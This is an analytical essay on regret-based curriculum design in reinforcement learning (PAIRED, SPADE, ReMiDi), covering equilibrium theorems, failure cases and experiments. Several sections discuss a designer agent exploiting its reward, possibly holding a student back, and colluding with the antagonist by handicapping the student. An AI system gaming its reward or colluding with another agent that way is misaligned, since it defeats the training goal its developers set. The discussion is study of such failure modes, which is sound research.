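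This conclusion is much weaker, because doing as well as the antagonist means little if the antagonist is bad. Suppose that the designer walls in the goal and the student and antagonist never move. None of the three can gain by changing alone, because the student and antagonist can't score on this maze and would both fail any other maze that the designer built. This is a Nash equilibrium and satisfies Theorem 10, but the student can't solve anything. Theorem 2 excludes it because the designer and antagonist could gain by switching together to a solvable maze and a policy that solves it. Another referee of Dennis and colleagues' paper asked how often such coordination happens in training and what it requires.

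### When no policy is best on every level

The two theorems are harder to reconcile when no single policy is best everywhere. Take two mazes that look identical from the start, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. A student that searches the correct side first reaches the goal on step 25 and scores 0.91, while one that searches the wrong side first reaches it on step 125 and scores 0.55. A student that always searches the left side first therefore has a regret of 0.36 on the maze with the goal on the right. The minimax regret policy is to flip a coin, which gives an average regret of 0.18 on each maze.

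If the antagonist has to use one policy for both mazes, Theorem 2's assumptions cannot all hold here. The student can copy the antagonist, so relative regret at equilibrium is at most zero. If the designer and antagonist also cannot gain by changing their choices together, then no combination of level and antagonist policy gives positive regret. The student would then have to be perfect on both mazes, but no policy is perfect on both.

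The assumptions become compatible if the antagonist's policy can depend on the level. The team can then choose at random between the left-hand maze with an antagonist that goes left and the right-hand maze with an antagonist that goes right. The student cannot copy this antagonist without knowing which maze it is in, and its best response includes the coin flip. Dennis and colleagues assume something similar when they define regret using an antagonist trained to optimality on one fixed level.

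But PAIRED trains a single antagonist on all the mazes, with the same restricted view as the student, so Theorem 10 is more relevant. It permits an equilibrium in which the designer always builds the left-hand maze and both players always go left. The designer would gain nothing by switching to the right-hand maze, because both players would score 0.55 there. The student's worst regret is 0.36, twice the minimum, but relative regret is zero on both mazes. Dennis and colleagues infer from Theorem 10 that a capable antagonist is enough for the student to learn a minimax regret policy, even without coordination. No antagonist can be capable enough in this example, because none can be best on both mazes.

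### From low regret to solved levels

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level if two conditions hold. There must be a single policy that succeeds on all of those levels, and the rewards must fall into two groups, success and failure, with a gap between the groups larger than the spread within either. Low regret alone does not guarantee that the student solves every solvable level. In 2026, Mead and colleagues still cite the guarantee for environments that meet the reward conditions.

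The maze reward used in the experiments does not meet these conditions. A failure scores zero and a success scores anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between a failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. In a larger grid with the same reward, a maze that took at least 200 steps would give a reward of at most 0.28. If learning to solve it made the student 100 steps slower on some other maze, the student would lose 0.36 there, and minimax regret would favour failing the long maze. If the speed bonus had weight *b* instead of 0.9, the reward condition would hold only when *b* is below one half. A bonus that small would still put easy mazes first.

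### What the theorems imply about motive

Theorem 2 treats the game as zero-sum, so the designer and antagonist gain whatever the student loses. A minimax regret student therefore minimizes the most the designer can gain from any level. If one policy is best on every level, the designer gains nothing from this student.

The designer's objective is opposed to the student's throughout. The designer still teaches, because the student keeps learning from whatever level is used against it. The theorem would hold equally for a designer that would get a much higher reward from a weak student, because the equilibrium condition compares levels against a fixed student and does not account for how a change of level changes the student.

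In training, the designer's levels change the student. The equilibrium result doesn't cover how long training takes to reach equilibrium or how much regret the designer collects along the way. A designer rewarded for the whole run could keep choosing a level like S in the three-level example, and its student might never get near the equilibrium. The theorems don't rule this out, and only the form of its update keeps PAIRED's designer from doing it on purpose.

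### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Training can reach an equilibrium only if one exists. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that the problem is finite, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Without one, there can be a gap between the lowest worst-case regret the student can ensure and the highest regret the designer can ensure.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge, and Monette and colleagues consider convergence unlikely for PAIRED. The original analysis describes the game as a payoff table in which the student picks from a finite set of deterministic policies. In practice, the student and designer are neural networks trained with gradients, and their objective is nonconvex for the student and nonconcave for the designer. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply to the network weights,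 and small improvements can lead either network to a point that is only locally good.

Monette and colleagues replace the neural designer with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a finite set, to get a convergence guarantee. The designer gets a bonus for spreading the probability widely, so its side of the problem has a single best answer. They prove that training will eventually produce a student whose weights no small gradient step can improve much, if the designer learns much faster than the student. PAIRED, by contrast, used the same learning rate for all its maze agents.

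The guarantee covers only the best student found during training, which need not be the last and may be only locally optimal. Monette and colleagues also changed parts of the algorithm that the proof relies on, because the changes improved performance, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. In the maze environment, where they could calculate regret exactly, the regret version performed much better than the other methods on each student's worst solvable levels. This result supports using regret to make a student robust.

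### The same argument for language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) applies the argument to language models. A single model writes training environments as Python programs and then learns to solve them. For each environment it also writes a hint, and regret is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. The hinted model replaces the antagonist. An impossible environment again gives the designer no reward, because the hint doesn't help.

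Liu and colleagues prove that at every pure Nash equilibrium, where the student commits to one policy, the student has zero regret on every valid environment. This result is stronger than Theorem 2, but it requires stronger assumptions. They assume that a hint always raises the score to the best achievable without one, and that some policy can match the hinted scores on every environment without hints. Together these imply that one policy is best on every environment, which rules out cases like the two mazes above. They also treat the hints as fixed, although in training a designer could increase regret by writing a more revealing hint. They prompt the designer not to give away the exact answer.

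In the training runs, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the student's success rate without hints and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. Liu and colleagues use the success-rate term to control difficulty, and they use regret to select among environments of suitable difficulty. This is sensible because regret is highest when the student always fails, but it means their results do not show that regret alone would be enough to teach the student.

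The second part also depends on what the student learns. Liu and colleagues measure the success rate over the whole time the student trains on a set of environments, which is four training steps for games. If the student masters a game so quickly that its average success rate exceeds 60%, the designer earns less for that game. PAIRED's reward has no such term.

### The maze and hopper experiments

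Dennis and colleagues tested whether a curriculum of increasing difficulty appears. Over five random seeds, they tracked the number of wall blocks, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest route in each designer's mazes, along with the route lengths of the mazes that students solved. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable routes. Minimax students solved routes of about the same length as students trained on random mazes, even with populations of designers and students.

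The argument predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't test the argument's steps separately. For example, it didn't include a comparison without the speed bonus. Dennis and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the length of the routes solved late in training, so the curves show what PAIRED can do under favourable settings.

Dennis and colleagues tested the coordination assumption indirectly, with two variants of PAIRED that have no fixed antagonist. One measures regret as the gap between the best agent in a population and the average agent. The other has two agents and treats whichever is currently better as the antagonist. Both variants produced less complex mazes than standard PAIRED. Their agents also did worse on unfamiliar mazes, though still better than agents trained with minimax or on random mazes. Dennis and colleagues took this as a sign that coordination matters,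 but the evidence is weak because the variants also change how PAIRED estimates regret.

The transfer tests used six layouts that the students had not trained on. All methods did well in an empty room and reasonably well with 50 scattered blocks, though minimax students were clearly worse with the blocks. The differences grew in the harder layouts, which included the two hand-made mazes, Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED's students succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts at Labyrinth and 9 of 50 at Maze, compared with 5 and 0 for minimax students. These students came from different settings than the ones in the complexity experiment, so the results do not directly link longer training mazes to better transfer.

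The hopping-robot experiment is a better test of the claim that regret discourages impossible levels. The designer applied forces to the robot on a schedule that could not react to its movements, and the maximum force rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. At full strength, the minimax designer left the student with no reward. PAIRED's designer could use the same force but kept the task solvable, and its students later coped better with changes in mass and friction. The student and the antagonist faced the same forces, so a schedule that made hopping impossible would have given PAIRED's designer no reward.

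These are early results from small environments, and in some later runs PAIRED's levels grew simpler as training continued.

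## When the student falls behind the antagonist

PAIRED's designer receives the gap between the antagonist's score and the student's as its reward, and very different pairs of players can produce the same gap. Suppose the best possible return on a race track is 900. If the antagonist scores 900 and the student 600, the designer gets 300. It also gets 300 if the antagonist scores 400 and the student 100, although the student's true regret is now 800.

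The designer therefore doesn't need hard levels to earn a high reward. An easy level that the antagonist solves and the student fails may give the highest reward, because the antagonist scores highest on easy tasks. The case for PAIRED includes this as a strength, since a student should start with easy levels and move on to harder ones. But if only the antagonist learns, the designer can keep earning reward from easy levels even if the student never improves.

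### The car-racing runs

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) describes this failure in CarRacing, a simulated driving task. The designer places 12 control points, one per move, and a program joins them with smooth curves to make a closed track. Each player sees the car from above in a 96-by-96-pixel image and controls the steering, gas and brake. The player gains reward for each new piece of road it drives over and loses a little at each time step.

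Early in training, the designer found tracks on which the student did much worse than the antagonist. The student's average return on the training tracks levelled off and stayed below the antagonist's throughout. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, while the antagonist kept scoring well. After 5 million steps the student still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

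The students also did badly on the 20 replicas of Formula One tracks. Ten students trained with PAIRED had an average return of 26, against 531 for those trained with the robust version of prioritized level replay. On nine of the tracks, the PAIRED students' average return was negative because their penalties exceeded the rewards they earned by driving.

Jiang and colleagues had already reported the failure in 2021, writing that the designer "overexploits the relative advantages of the antagonist" and that its students could no longer drive even the original, simpler CarRacing tracks. "No longer" suggests that the students had lost a skill, while Mediratta and colleagues describe students that failed to learn in the first place.

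Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the wrong sequence of early tasks can leave an agent unable to learn anything. The sequence cannot be the whole explanation, because the antagonist used the same algorithm on the same tracks and learned to drive them. Bad luck in the student's exploration cannot explain the gap alone either, because the antagonist should then have fallen behind in about half of the runs. The ten students' results are close enough together to imply that all ten drove badly.

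The designer's reward can explain why the student falls behind rather than the antagonist. When the antagonist is ahead on one kind of track, the designer gets more reward for that kind and builds more of it. When the student is ahead, the reward is negative, or zero in versions that ignore negative values, and the designer builds less of it. Small random differences between the players therefore grow when they favour the antagonist and tend to fade when they favour the student. The published algorithm also rewards the two players differently, which could add to the effect.

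This process still happens only if the student doesn't learn from its failures, since practice would normally remove a weakness. Mediratta and colleagues attribute this lack of learning to poor exploration, where the student doesn't find the behaviour that would earn it more reward. Their default settings gave neither player extra reward for trying a wider range of actions.

### Whether the designer was keeping the student weak

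The tracks get easier, the student stays weak, and the designer keeps its reward. A designer that holds its student back would likely produce these curves, but a designer that responds only to the current gap would produce them too.

For example, suppose the antagonist scores 850 on a round track and 500 on a winding one, while the student scores 200 and 150. The gap is 650 on the round track and 350 on the winding one. A designer trained on the one-level reward will move towards round tracks and keep building them as long as the scores stay like this, whether the student is about to learn to drive them or never will. This greedy explanation fits PAIRED, whose update gives a level no credit for regret on later levels.

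Steering would be easier to recognize if the designer gave up some reward early and earned more later. In the published curves, the student never matches or outperforms the antagonist. But the curves are averages, so they could hide small sacrifices of reward.

The designer may also have stopped exploring, in which case it would keep building round tracks even if other tracks now produced a larger gap. Mediratta and colleagues found the clearest signs of this in mazes.

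### Mazes that grow emptier

The entropy of a designer's policy measures how widely it spreads its choices. If it gives each possible move a probability *p*, the entropy is

Entropy = −Σ p × log p

with the sum taken over all the moves. For a wall that can go in any of 169 cells, the entropy is about 5.1 when every cell is equally likely and zero when the designer always picks the same one. Some decline is a normal part of learning, because a designer has to favour good levels over bad ones. The decline becomes a collapse if the designer commits to a narrow set of levels before it has found good ones.

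Mediratta and colleagues saw such a collapse in two maze experiments, one that gave the designer 25 moves for placing walls and one that varied the number of moves at random between 0 and 60. In both, PAIRED's mazes grew sparse during training, and sample mazes were often empty. The designer could keep mazes sparse by placing walls on occupied cells. They blame poor exploration, since the designer's single late reward depends on two players that are also changing.

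In the 25-block maze experiment, unlike in car racing, the student and antagonist had nearly equal training returns. Both did well on the sparse mazes, so the designer received little relative regret. As in car racing, though, the environments became simpler and the student did poorly on harder tests.

The maze results are hard to explain as the designer holding the student back, because a designer that is rewarded for a weak student should earn high regret, and this one earned very little. Exploiting the current gap between the student and the antagonist does not explain them either, because there was hardly any gap. The maze runs are therefore good evidence that the designer failed to optimise its own objective. In CarRacing the designer kept a large reward, so the cause is less clear.

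### An entropy bonus and copying

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first adds each policy's entropy, multiplied by a small constant, to its training objective. The constant had been zero for all three policies. In CarRacing, they raised it to 0.1 for the designer and 0.05 for the student and antagonist. In the 60-block mazes, they raised it to 0.05 for the designer and 0.005 for the other two.

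The second repair is behavioural cloning, in which one player learns to copy the other. In the one-way version, the student's training includes a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the antagonist's:

Penalty = Σ A(action) × log [ A(action) / S(action) ]

Here A and S are the probabilities that the antagonist and the student assign to an action in the same situation. The penalty is zero when the two agree, and training averages it over the situations that the student encounters. In the two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student.

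The table gives the average return on the Formula One tracks and the average success rate on 12 test mazes. The driving results come from ten random seeds and the maze results from five.

| Training method | Formula One tracks | Mazes, 25-block training | Mazes, 60-block training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
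| With two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With one-way cloning and bonus | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With two-way cloning and bonus | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 531 | 0.64 | not listed |
| ACCEL | not listed | not listed | 0.61 |

### What the entropy bonus shows

In CarRacing, the bonus alone was enough to avoid the failure. The tracks became more complex, with sharper turns, and the students' average return rose from 26 to 498. The designer still received relative regret, so a weak student would have earned it more reward over the whole run. That incentive is therefore not enough to produce the failure.

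The result is weaker evidence about what went wrong without the bonus, because several explanations fit it. The designer may have lost the ability to explore, which the bonus would restore. It may have settled on round tracks because they actually gave the largest gap, in which case the bonus would help by making it build other tracks too. It may even have learned to hold the student back, and the bonus would disrupt that if it required repeatedly building one kind of track.

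The experiment also changed the designer and the players at the same time. A student that tries more actions may discover how to drive a round track, which would close the gap without any change in the designer's behaviour. Separate runs with the bonus for only the designer or only the student would help separate these effects.

Part of the gain may come from better tuning. Mediratta and colleagues tested several settings for each repair but kept Jiang and colleagues' settings for plain PAIRED. They also chose among the settings using three of the Formula One tracks and three of the mazes that appear in the final results. This overlap matters little, because PAIRED still averages 27 without the three tracks, compared with 500 for PAIRED with the bonus. Leaving out the three mazes does not change the order of the 25-block results for PAIRED, PAIRED with the bonus, PAIRED with the bonus and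 one-way cloning, and robust replay.

The inherited settings matter more. For their 2020 transfer tests on unfamiliar mazes, Dennis and colleagues set the designer's entropy constant to 0.1. The version that Mediratta and colleagues repaired had the constant at zero, which partly explains its collapse. However, Dennis and colleagues also got increasingly complex mazes with the constant at zero in a different experiment.

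### What copying the antagonist shows

Cloning addresses the student's learning by having it copy the antagonist, which in CarRacing can already drive the tracks that the student fails. Copying should have solved most of the problem if the student had only failed to discover good driving, but one-way cloning alone brought the average only to 129, and two-way cloning to 220. The narrow choice of tracks probably mattered too, because a student that copies a driver of round tracks may still be poorly prepared for Monaco.

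Two-way cloning with the bonus did best, at 641, and beat robust replay. One-way cloning with the bonus reached only 386, worse than the bonus alone. Mediratta and colleagues do not explain why the antagonist also had to copy the student. Perhaps the student, though behind overall, had learned something useful that the antagonist lacked.

In the 25-block mazes, cloning alone lowered the success rate from 0.24 to 0.18. This fits the training returns, because copying helps little when the two players are already equally good. But once the bonus had made the mazes more varied, one-way cloning raised the average from 0.45 to 0.59.

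The 60-block results fit this account less well. One-way cloning alone raised success from 0.21 to 0.49, nearly as much as the bonus did, while two-way cloning lowered it to 0.11. Any explanation of a single figure should be tentative, because the experiments used five seeds and results varied widely between similar experiments.

Cloning the antagonist's behavior cannot show whether the designer was acting on a long-run incentive. As the student comes to act like the antagonist, relative regret falls on the current level and on later ones, which removes the gap that a designer depends on with or without that incentive. Cloning could be a useful safeguard in either case. A student that quickly learns whatever the antagonist learns can't stay far behind, so a designer would gain less by trying to keep it there.

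### A designer that does not learn

Mediratta and colleagues also ran a version of PAIRED without a trained designer. It randomly edits stored levels, as ACCEL does, and ranks levels by the relative regret between the student and the antagonist. In the 60-block mazes, this version had an average success rate of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for PAIRED and 0.61 for ACCEL.

A random editor has no policy that could collapse, and it can't learn to hold a student back. It gets better results than PAIRED with the same kind of regret estimate, which suggests that much of PAIRED's trouble in mazes came from training the designer rather than from relative regret itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because the random-editor version also stores and replays levels, and the players learn only from the replayed ones.

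A further experiment, with ten seeds, helps show whether the entropy bonus benefited the designer or the players. Combining the random editor with one-way cloning gave a success rate of 0.79, slightly above ACCEL's 0.75 in the same comparison. Adding the entropy bonus to this combination lowered the rate to 0.61. The published pseudocode never updates the level generator, so the bonus can only have affected the two players. If more exploration by the players does not help here, the bonus in the earlier maze runs probably worked through the designer. However, Mediratta and colleagues did not tune the settings for these combinations, and CarRacing may be different.

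### The designer's alliance with the antagonist

In PAIRED's published algorithm, the designer and the antagonist receive the same reward, so the designer has an incentive to help the antagonist in ways that teach the student nothing.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case of this kind as collusion. PAIRED's designer seemed to tell the two players apart, applying stronger forces to the student and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the difference in their scores, which benefited both the designer and the antagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the designer could identify, which would have made it easier for the designer to favour it.

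Such a designer is exploiting a loophole. Its reward on a single level is enough to explain this, because the extra force lowers the student's score in the same episode.

In the published experiment with the hopping robot, the designer could not set the two players different tasks, because both received the same forces. The same is true in the mazes and on the race tracks, where both players face the same finished level. The designer can still favour the antagonist by choosing levels that happen to suit it.

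A further weakness of the alliance is that it relies on one particular antagonist. Dennis and colleagues were concerned that this player might get stuck and limit the complexity of the levels, which led them to try their two variants without a fixed antagonist. In both, regret is the best score in a population of players minus the population's average. For Flexible PAIRED, whose population is just two players with scores *a* and *b*, this becomes

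Regret = max(a, b) − (a + b)/2 = |a − b|/2

The designer now receives half the gap between the players, whoever is ahead. It no longer has an incentive to favour one player permanently, but it still gains from a lasting gap. If one player falls behind and stops learning, the designer can build levels that are easy for the other and receive half the difference each time.

The new formula also rewards the designer for chance differences in score. If both players independently solve a level with probability p, and success is worth 1, their scores differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The designer's average reward is then p(1 − p), which is highest when each player succeeds half the time. Such levels are often good for learning, so this could be an advantage. The original estimate has a similar effect because it uses the antagonist's best run.

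Dennis and colleagues took the poorer maze results of both variants as a sign that the alliance matters. With the random editor, Mediratta and colleagues also got worse results without a fixed antagonist (0.36 for the flexible estimate, against 0.50 with one). No designer was learning in that comparison, so a loss of coordination between designer and antagonist cannot explain the difference. This weakens the 2020 results as evidence about the alliance.

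### Designing web pages

The order was reversed in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021). Its designer assembles websites from 40 ready-made components, such as text boxes, menus and shopping carts. The players are told, for example, to book a flight on a given date, and have to enter each piece of information in the right place. They get 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, with smaller rewards for correct entries and a small penalty for each step.

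Standard PAIRED failed to learn in this setting, and the flexible version did considerably better. One reason, according to Gur and colleagues, is that two separate players score nearly the same early in training, so the gap between them is too small for the designer to identify useful websites. The flexible estimate is never negative, which they found gave a more consistent signal.

They also point out a weakness of the fixed antagonist. If it stops improving, the designer can only train the student to match it. Once the student catches up, relative regret disappears and the curriculum stalls, even if both players are still bad at most websites. The reverse happened in CarRacing, where the antagonist kept its lead and the student stopped improving. The experiments do not show how much of PAIRED's failure on the web came from a stalled antagonist and how much from the weak signal at the start.

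Gur and colleagues claim that the designer in the flexible version will keep improving the weaker player as long as there is a gap. This assumes that the weaker player learns from the levels on which it is behind. The CarRacing student did not learn from them, and halving the gap or changing who counts as the antagonist would not by itself have taught it to drive.

They therefore added a second term to the designer's objective. It encourages the designer to add components when the better player earns positive rewards and to leave them out when that player's rewards are negative. This helped both the standard and flexible versions. With the flexible version, success exceeded 80% on some of the easiest test websites.

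### When neither player succeeds

A year later, the same group tested a revised version on websites and on grid worlds with several subtasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. In Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, the designer's reward is a weighted average of population regret and a difficulty term. If N is the number of components in a level and N_max is the largest number allowed, the difficulty term is

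- N/N_max if the best player's score is above an upper threshold,
- −N/N_max if its score is below a lower threshold,
- zero in between.

A designer that builds a large level nobody can solve now loses reward, whereas under relative regret alone it would get zero. In the grid worlds, often no player received any reward, so the regret was zero and training stalled. With the difficulty term, the players solved 45% of tasks, compared with 16% for PAIRED. On five kinds of test website, the new method succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 6% to 20% for PAIRED.

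The website comparison used a population of only two players, the same number as PAIRED, so the gain did not come from training more players. The difficulty term seems to have contributed most. It was enough by itself on easier tasks such as entering payment details, but combining it with regret worked better on more complicated websites.

The term changes the designer's incentive as well as its learning signal. The designer is now rewarded when the best player becomes strong enough to solve larger levels. This term gives it no reward when the weaker player improves, and the regret term still rewards a gap between the two. On a single level, the designer does best by building a large website that one player completes and the other fails. If only one player will be deployed at the end, it would be important to choose the right one.

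Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that PAIRED's designer is hard to train. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) cites earlier work in attributing this difficulty to changing players and a single late reward. Mead and colleagues reran PAIRED in 2026 and found that in ordinary mazes it did about as well as domain randomization and worse than their own trained designer.

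The experiment with keys shows a limit of the antagonist that better exploration by the designer might not remove. Some test levels can be solved only by picking up a key. An antagonist that has never needed a key will probably fail these levels, just as the student does, so relative regret is close to zero even though true regret is high. The designer then has no incentive to build more levels with keys, and neither player gets the practice it needs. PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on the hand-made levels that required a key.

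## Regret that training cannot remove

With exact regret, PAIRED's designer would no longer depend on a fallible antagonist, but it could still settle on levels that teach the student nothing. A level can have high regret because the student lacks the information it would need to do better. Such levels are an exception to the usual argument for regret, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates, that the levels with the most regret are the best to learn from.

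*Irreducible regret* is regret that no single policy can remove, because the student cannot tell apart levels that need different behaviour. For a set of levels, it equals the lowest worst-case regret that any one policy can reach. It is zero if one policy is best on every level in the set. For the two mazes in the earlier coin-flip example, it was 0.18.

The main proofs in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assume that the student sees the whole level, which avoids the problem of regret that training cannot remove. If the student sees only part of the level, the robustness guarantee needs a correction for the lowest regret that a fixed policy can reach.

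### The T-maze example

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how irreducible regret can take over a curriculum. Their example has two T-mazes, which look identical to the student but have the goal on opposite sides. The student gets 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one. If it goes left with probability q, then

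Regret with the goal on the left = 1 − (2q − 1) = 2(1 − q)

Regret with the goal on the right = 1 − (1 − 2q) = 2q

The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1.0 or more. Even with more practice, the best the student can do is flip a coin, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1.0 on each maze.

The designer can also build ordinary mazes, where the student gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even if the student fails every one. A designer that maximizes regret therefore always prefers a T-maze. At equilibrium it builds each T-maze half the time and never builds ordinary mazes, all of which the student could learn to solve.

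Beukman and colleagues call it *regret stagnation* when training is stuck on levels of irreducible regret while other levels could still teach the student something. The equilibrium theorem still holds, because the student's worst regret is 1.0 and no policy could lower it. But a student that flips a coin on T-mazes satisfies the theorem whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. Minimax regret does not distinguish between these outcomes, so which one training produces depends on chance and on the student's starting weights.

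An older example of unavoidable regret appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Every policy has regret in at least one of the two, and that regret keeps growing because the agent cannot undo its choice. In a T-maze, the student's regret is limited to one episode, but a regret-maximizing designer keeps presenting such mazes, so the student incurs that regret repeatedly.

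### No long-run motive is needed

The designer in this example has exact regret and is perfectly short-sighted, yet it leaves out all the training that would help. The one-level reward itself causes this, because it is 1.0 for a T-maze and at most 0.9 for anything else.

A T-maze resembles the version of the three-level example in which level S, which teaches nothing, had the highest regret. The student failed to learn from S because it never happened to find the goal. Better exploration could fix that, but it cannot remove the regret in a T-maze, because nothing the student could discover in one episode would carry over to the next.

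A designer rewarded for regret over the whole training run would also favor T-mazes, since training cannot remove their regret. If the student changes in small steps and learns equally fast in both directions, the designer gains almost nothing by steering it, for example by building left-hand mazes until the student always goes left and then switching to right-hand ones. As the student's probability q of going left rises, each left-hand maze gives a regret of 2(1 − q). As q falls back through the same values, each right-hand maze gives 2q. The two add up to 2 at each value of q, so a full cycle averages 1.0 per maze, the same as a coin flip. In this case, a curriculum full of T-mazes is not evidence that the designer has a long-run motive.

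### What PAIRED would do on T-mazes

Beukman and colleagues did not train PAIRED on T-mazes, so this is a prediction from its reward. Suppose the antagonist goes left with probability a and the student with probability q. If the designer compared their average scores, it would receive 2(a − q) for a left-hand maze and 2(q − a) for a right-hand one, so it would build the maze on which the antagonist outscored the student. If the antagonist went left more often than the student, both would practise on left-hand mazes until the student caught up. Training could then stay at the one-sided equilibrium described earlier.

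PAIRED's actual estimate, which uses the antagonist's best run and the student's average run, can start the process again. Suppose that both players go left 90% of the time and play each maze four times. The expected estimate is about 0.20 for a left-hand maze and 0.49 for a right-hand one, because the antagonist has a 34% chance of going right at least once. The designer should then move to right-hand mazes. Once both players learn to go right, left-hand mazes have the higher expected estimate.

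The student would move back and forth in this way without any net learning, since its average score over the two mazes is zero whichever side it prefers. The cycle continues only while both players keep some randomness in their choices; otherwise, training stops on one side.

PAIRED may be less likely to stagnate than a designer that maximizes exact regret. The PAIRED designer's reward for T-mazes drops whenever both players settle on the same side, and an ordinary maze that only the antagonist can solve may then give a higher reward.

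### Playing the regret game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective as a remedy, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. It holds the student's behaviour fixed on the levels the designer has already covered and repeats the regret game on the rest. In the example, the first game produces the coin flip. The second excludes the T-mazes, so the designer can get a regret of at most 0.9 and has to build ordinary mazes. The process repeats until every level has been covered.

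If a sequence of observations and actions could have occurred on a covered level, the student must respond to it as it did before. It can change its behaviour in all other situations. The student can therefore only partly improve on an ordinary maze that looks like a T-maze for the first few steps, because it must take those steps in the old way.

The refinement theorem assumes that each round reaches equilibrium. It states that after every round:

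- the student's worst regret over all levels is still as low as any policy could make it;
- its regret on levels from earlier rounds is unchanged;
- its worst regret on the levels not yet covered is no higher than before.

The last part follows because the student could always keep its old policy. Improvement is not guaranteed, but if any policy still allowed has a lower worst-case regret on the remaining levels, the equilibrium policy will achieve that lower regret too.

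Beukman and colleagues show that the simpler approach of requiring minimax regret separately in every situation can make the student worse. In their example, an agent has to bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a sign that is right 99% of the time. Following the sign wins $98 on average, so its regret is $2. But if the agent treats the moment after seeing the sign as a new game, either level is still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. The minimax regret choice is then to ignore the sign and flip a coin, which raises the regret in the original game to $100. Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret avoids this by keeping behaviour from earlier rounds unchanged.

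### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) turns this objective into a training procedure:

1. Train a student and a designer on the ordinary regret game until they reach equilibrium.
2. Store the student's policy and the set of levels that the designer was using.
3. Start a new policy and a new designer. Update them only on experience that could not have come from the stored levels.
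4. Combine the policies. The student follows the old policy while its observations fit a stored level, and the new policy otherwise.
5. Store the new policy and levels, and repeat until the stored sets include every level.

The designer could be PAIRED's network or a store of levels. Beukman and colleagues used robust prioritized level replay, with a separate store for each round. Since there is no reliable way to tell when training has reached equilibrium, they moved to the next store after a fixed number of iterations. In the mazes, they used four stores, switching after 1,000 iterations and keeping the last one for the rest of training.

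ReMiDi trains one network throughout instead of keeping a separate policy for each round. It rejects new levels that the student cannot distinguish from earlier ones, and it updates the network only on the distinguishable parts of an episode. These updates can still alter the network's behaviour elsewhere, so ReMiDi preserves earlier behaviour only approximately.

### Experiments

The smallest experiment had six levels, each with one decision between two actions. The rewards for a right or wrong choice were ±0.1 on two levels, ±0.7 on two and ±1.0 on two. When the student could tell all six apart, training with an ordinary regret designer brought the student's regret to zero on every level. Beukman and colleagues then made the two levels in each pair indistinguishable to the student. The designer, a small trained policy, soon chose only the ±1.0 pair, and the student never reached the lowest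 possible regret on the other four levels.

In the published rewards, each of the other pairs combined a ±0.1 level with a ±0.7 level that needed the opposite action. Choosing by coin flip gives a regret of 0.7 on the ±0.7 level, while choosing that level's correct action seven times in eight lowers the worst regret in the pair to 0.175. ReMiDi reached the optimum on all the pairs. Beukman and colleagues note that a stronger entropy bonus or a slower designer might have helped the ordinary method, but it would still have sampled levels inefficiently.

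The larger experiments compared ReMiDi with robust prioritized level replay and with a version that kept the levels on which the student's return was lowest. Each used ten random seeds. In the maze experiment, each new level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze and was otherwise a maze with 25 randomly placed walls. Beukman and colleagues calculated regret exactly from the shortest route. Robust replay came to train students almost only on T-mazes, and they did poorly on standard test mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes in the first round and then rejected them, and its students solved more of the test mazes than either baseline's students did.

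A second maze experiment replaced the T-mazes with blindfolded levels, in which the student's observation was all zeros. Robust replay again chose these levels almost exclusively, and ReMiDi again did better. But this time, students trained with robust replay still solved many ordinary test mazes. Levels with high irreducible regret can evidently teach something useful, so wasted training cannot be measured by the share of such levels in a curriculum alone.

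The lever game gives the clearest result. The student pulls one of 64 levers, and on some levels it can see which one is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1 if the answer is visible, or 10 and −10 if it is hidden. Guessing at random on a hidden level therefore has a regret of about 19.7, while no visible level can have a regret above 2. Students trained with ReMiDi and those trained with robust replay both succeeded about 1 time in 64 on hidden levels, which is the best possible, so both had minimized their worst regret. On visible levels, ReMiDi's students were always right, while those trained with robust replay failed because they had barely practised them.

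The last experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk despite disturbances to its movements. On the others, it had to guess which of two actions was correct, with a reward of 10,000 for a right guess and −10,000 for a wrong one. The table shows the average return after training when the robot walked without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
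|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust prioritized level replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest-return replay | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

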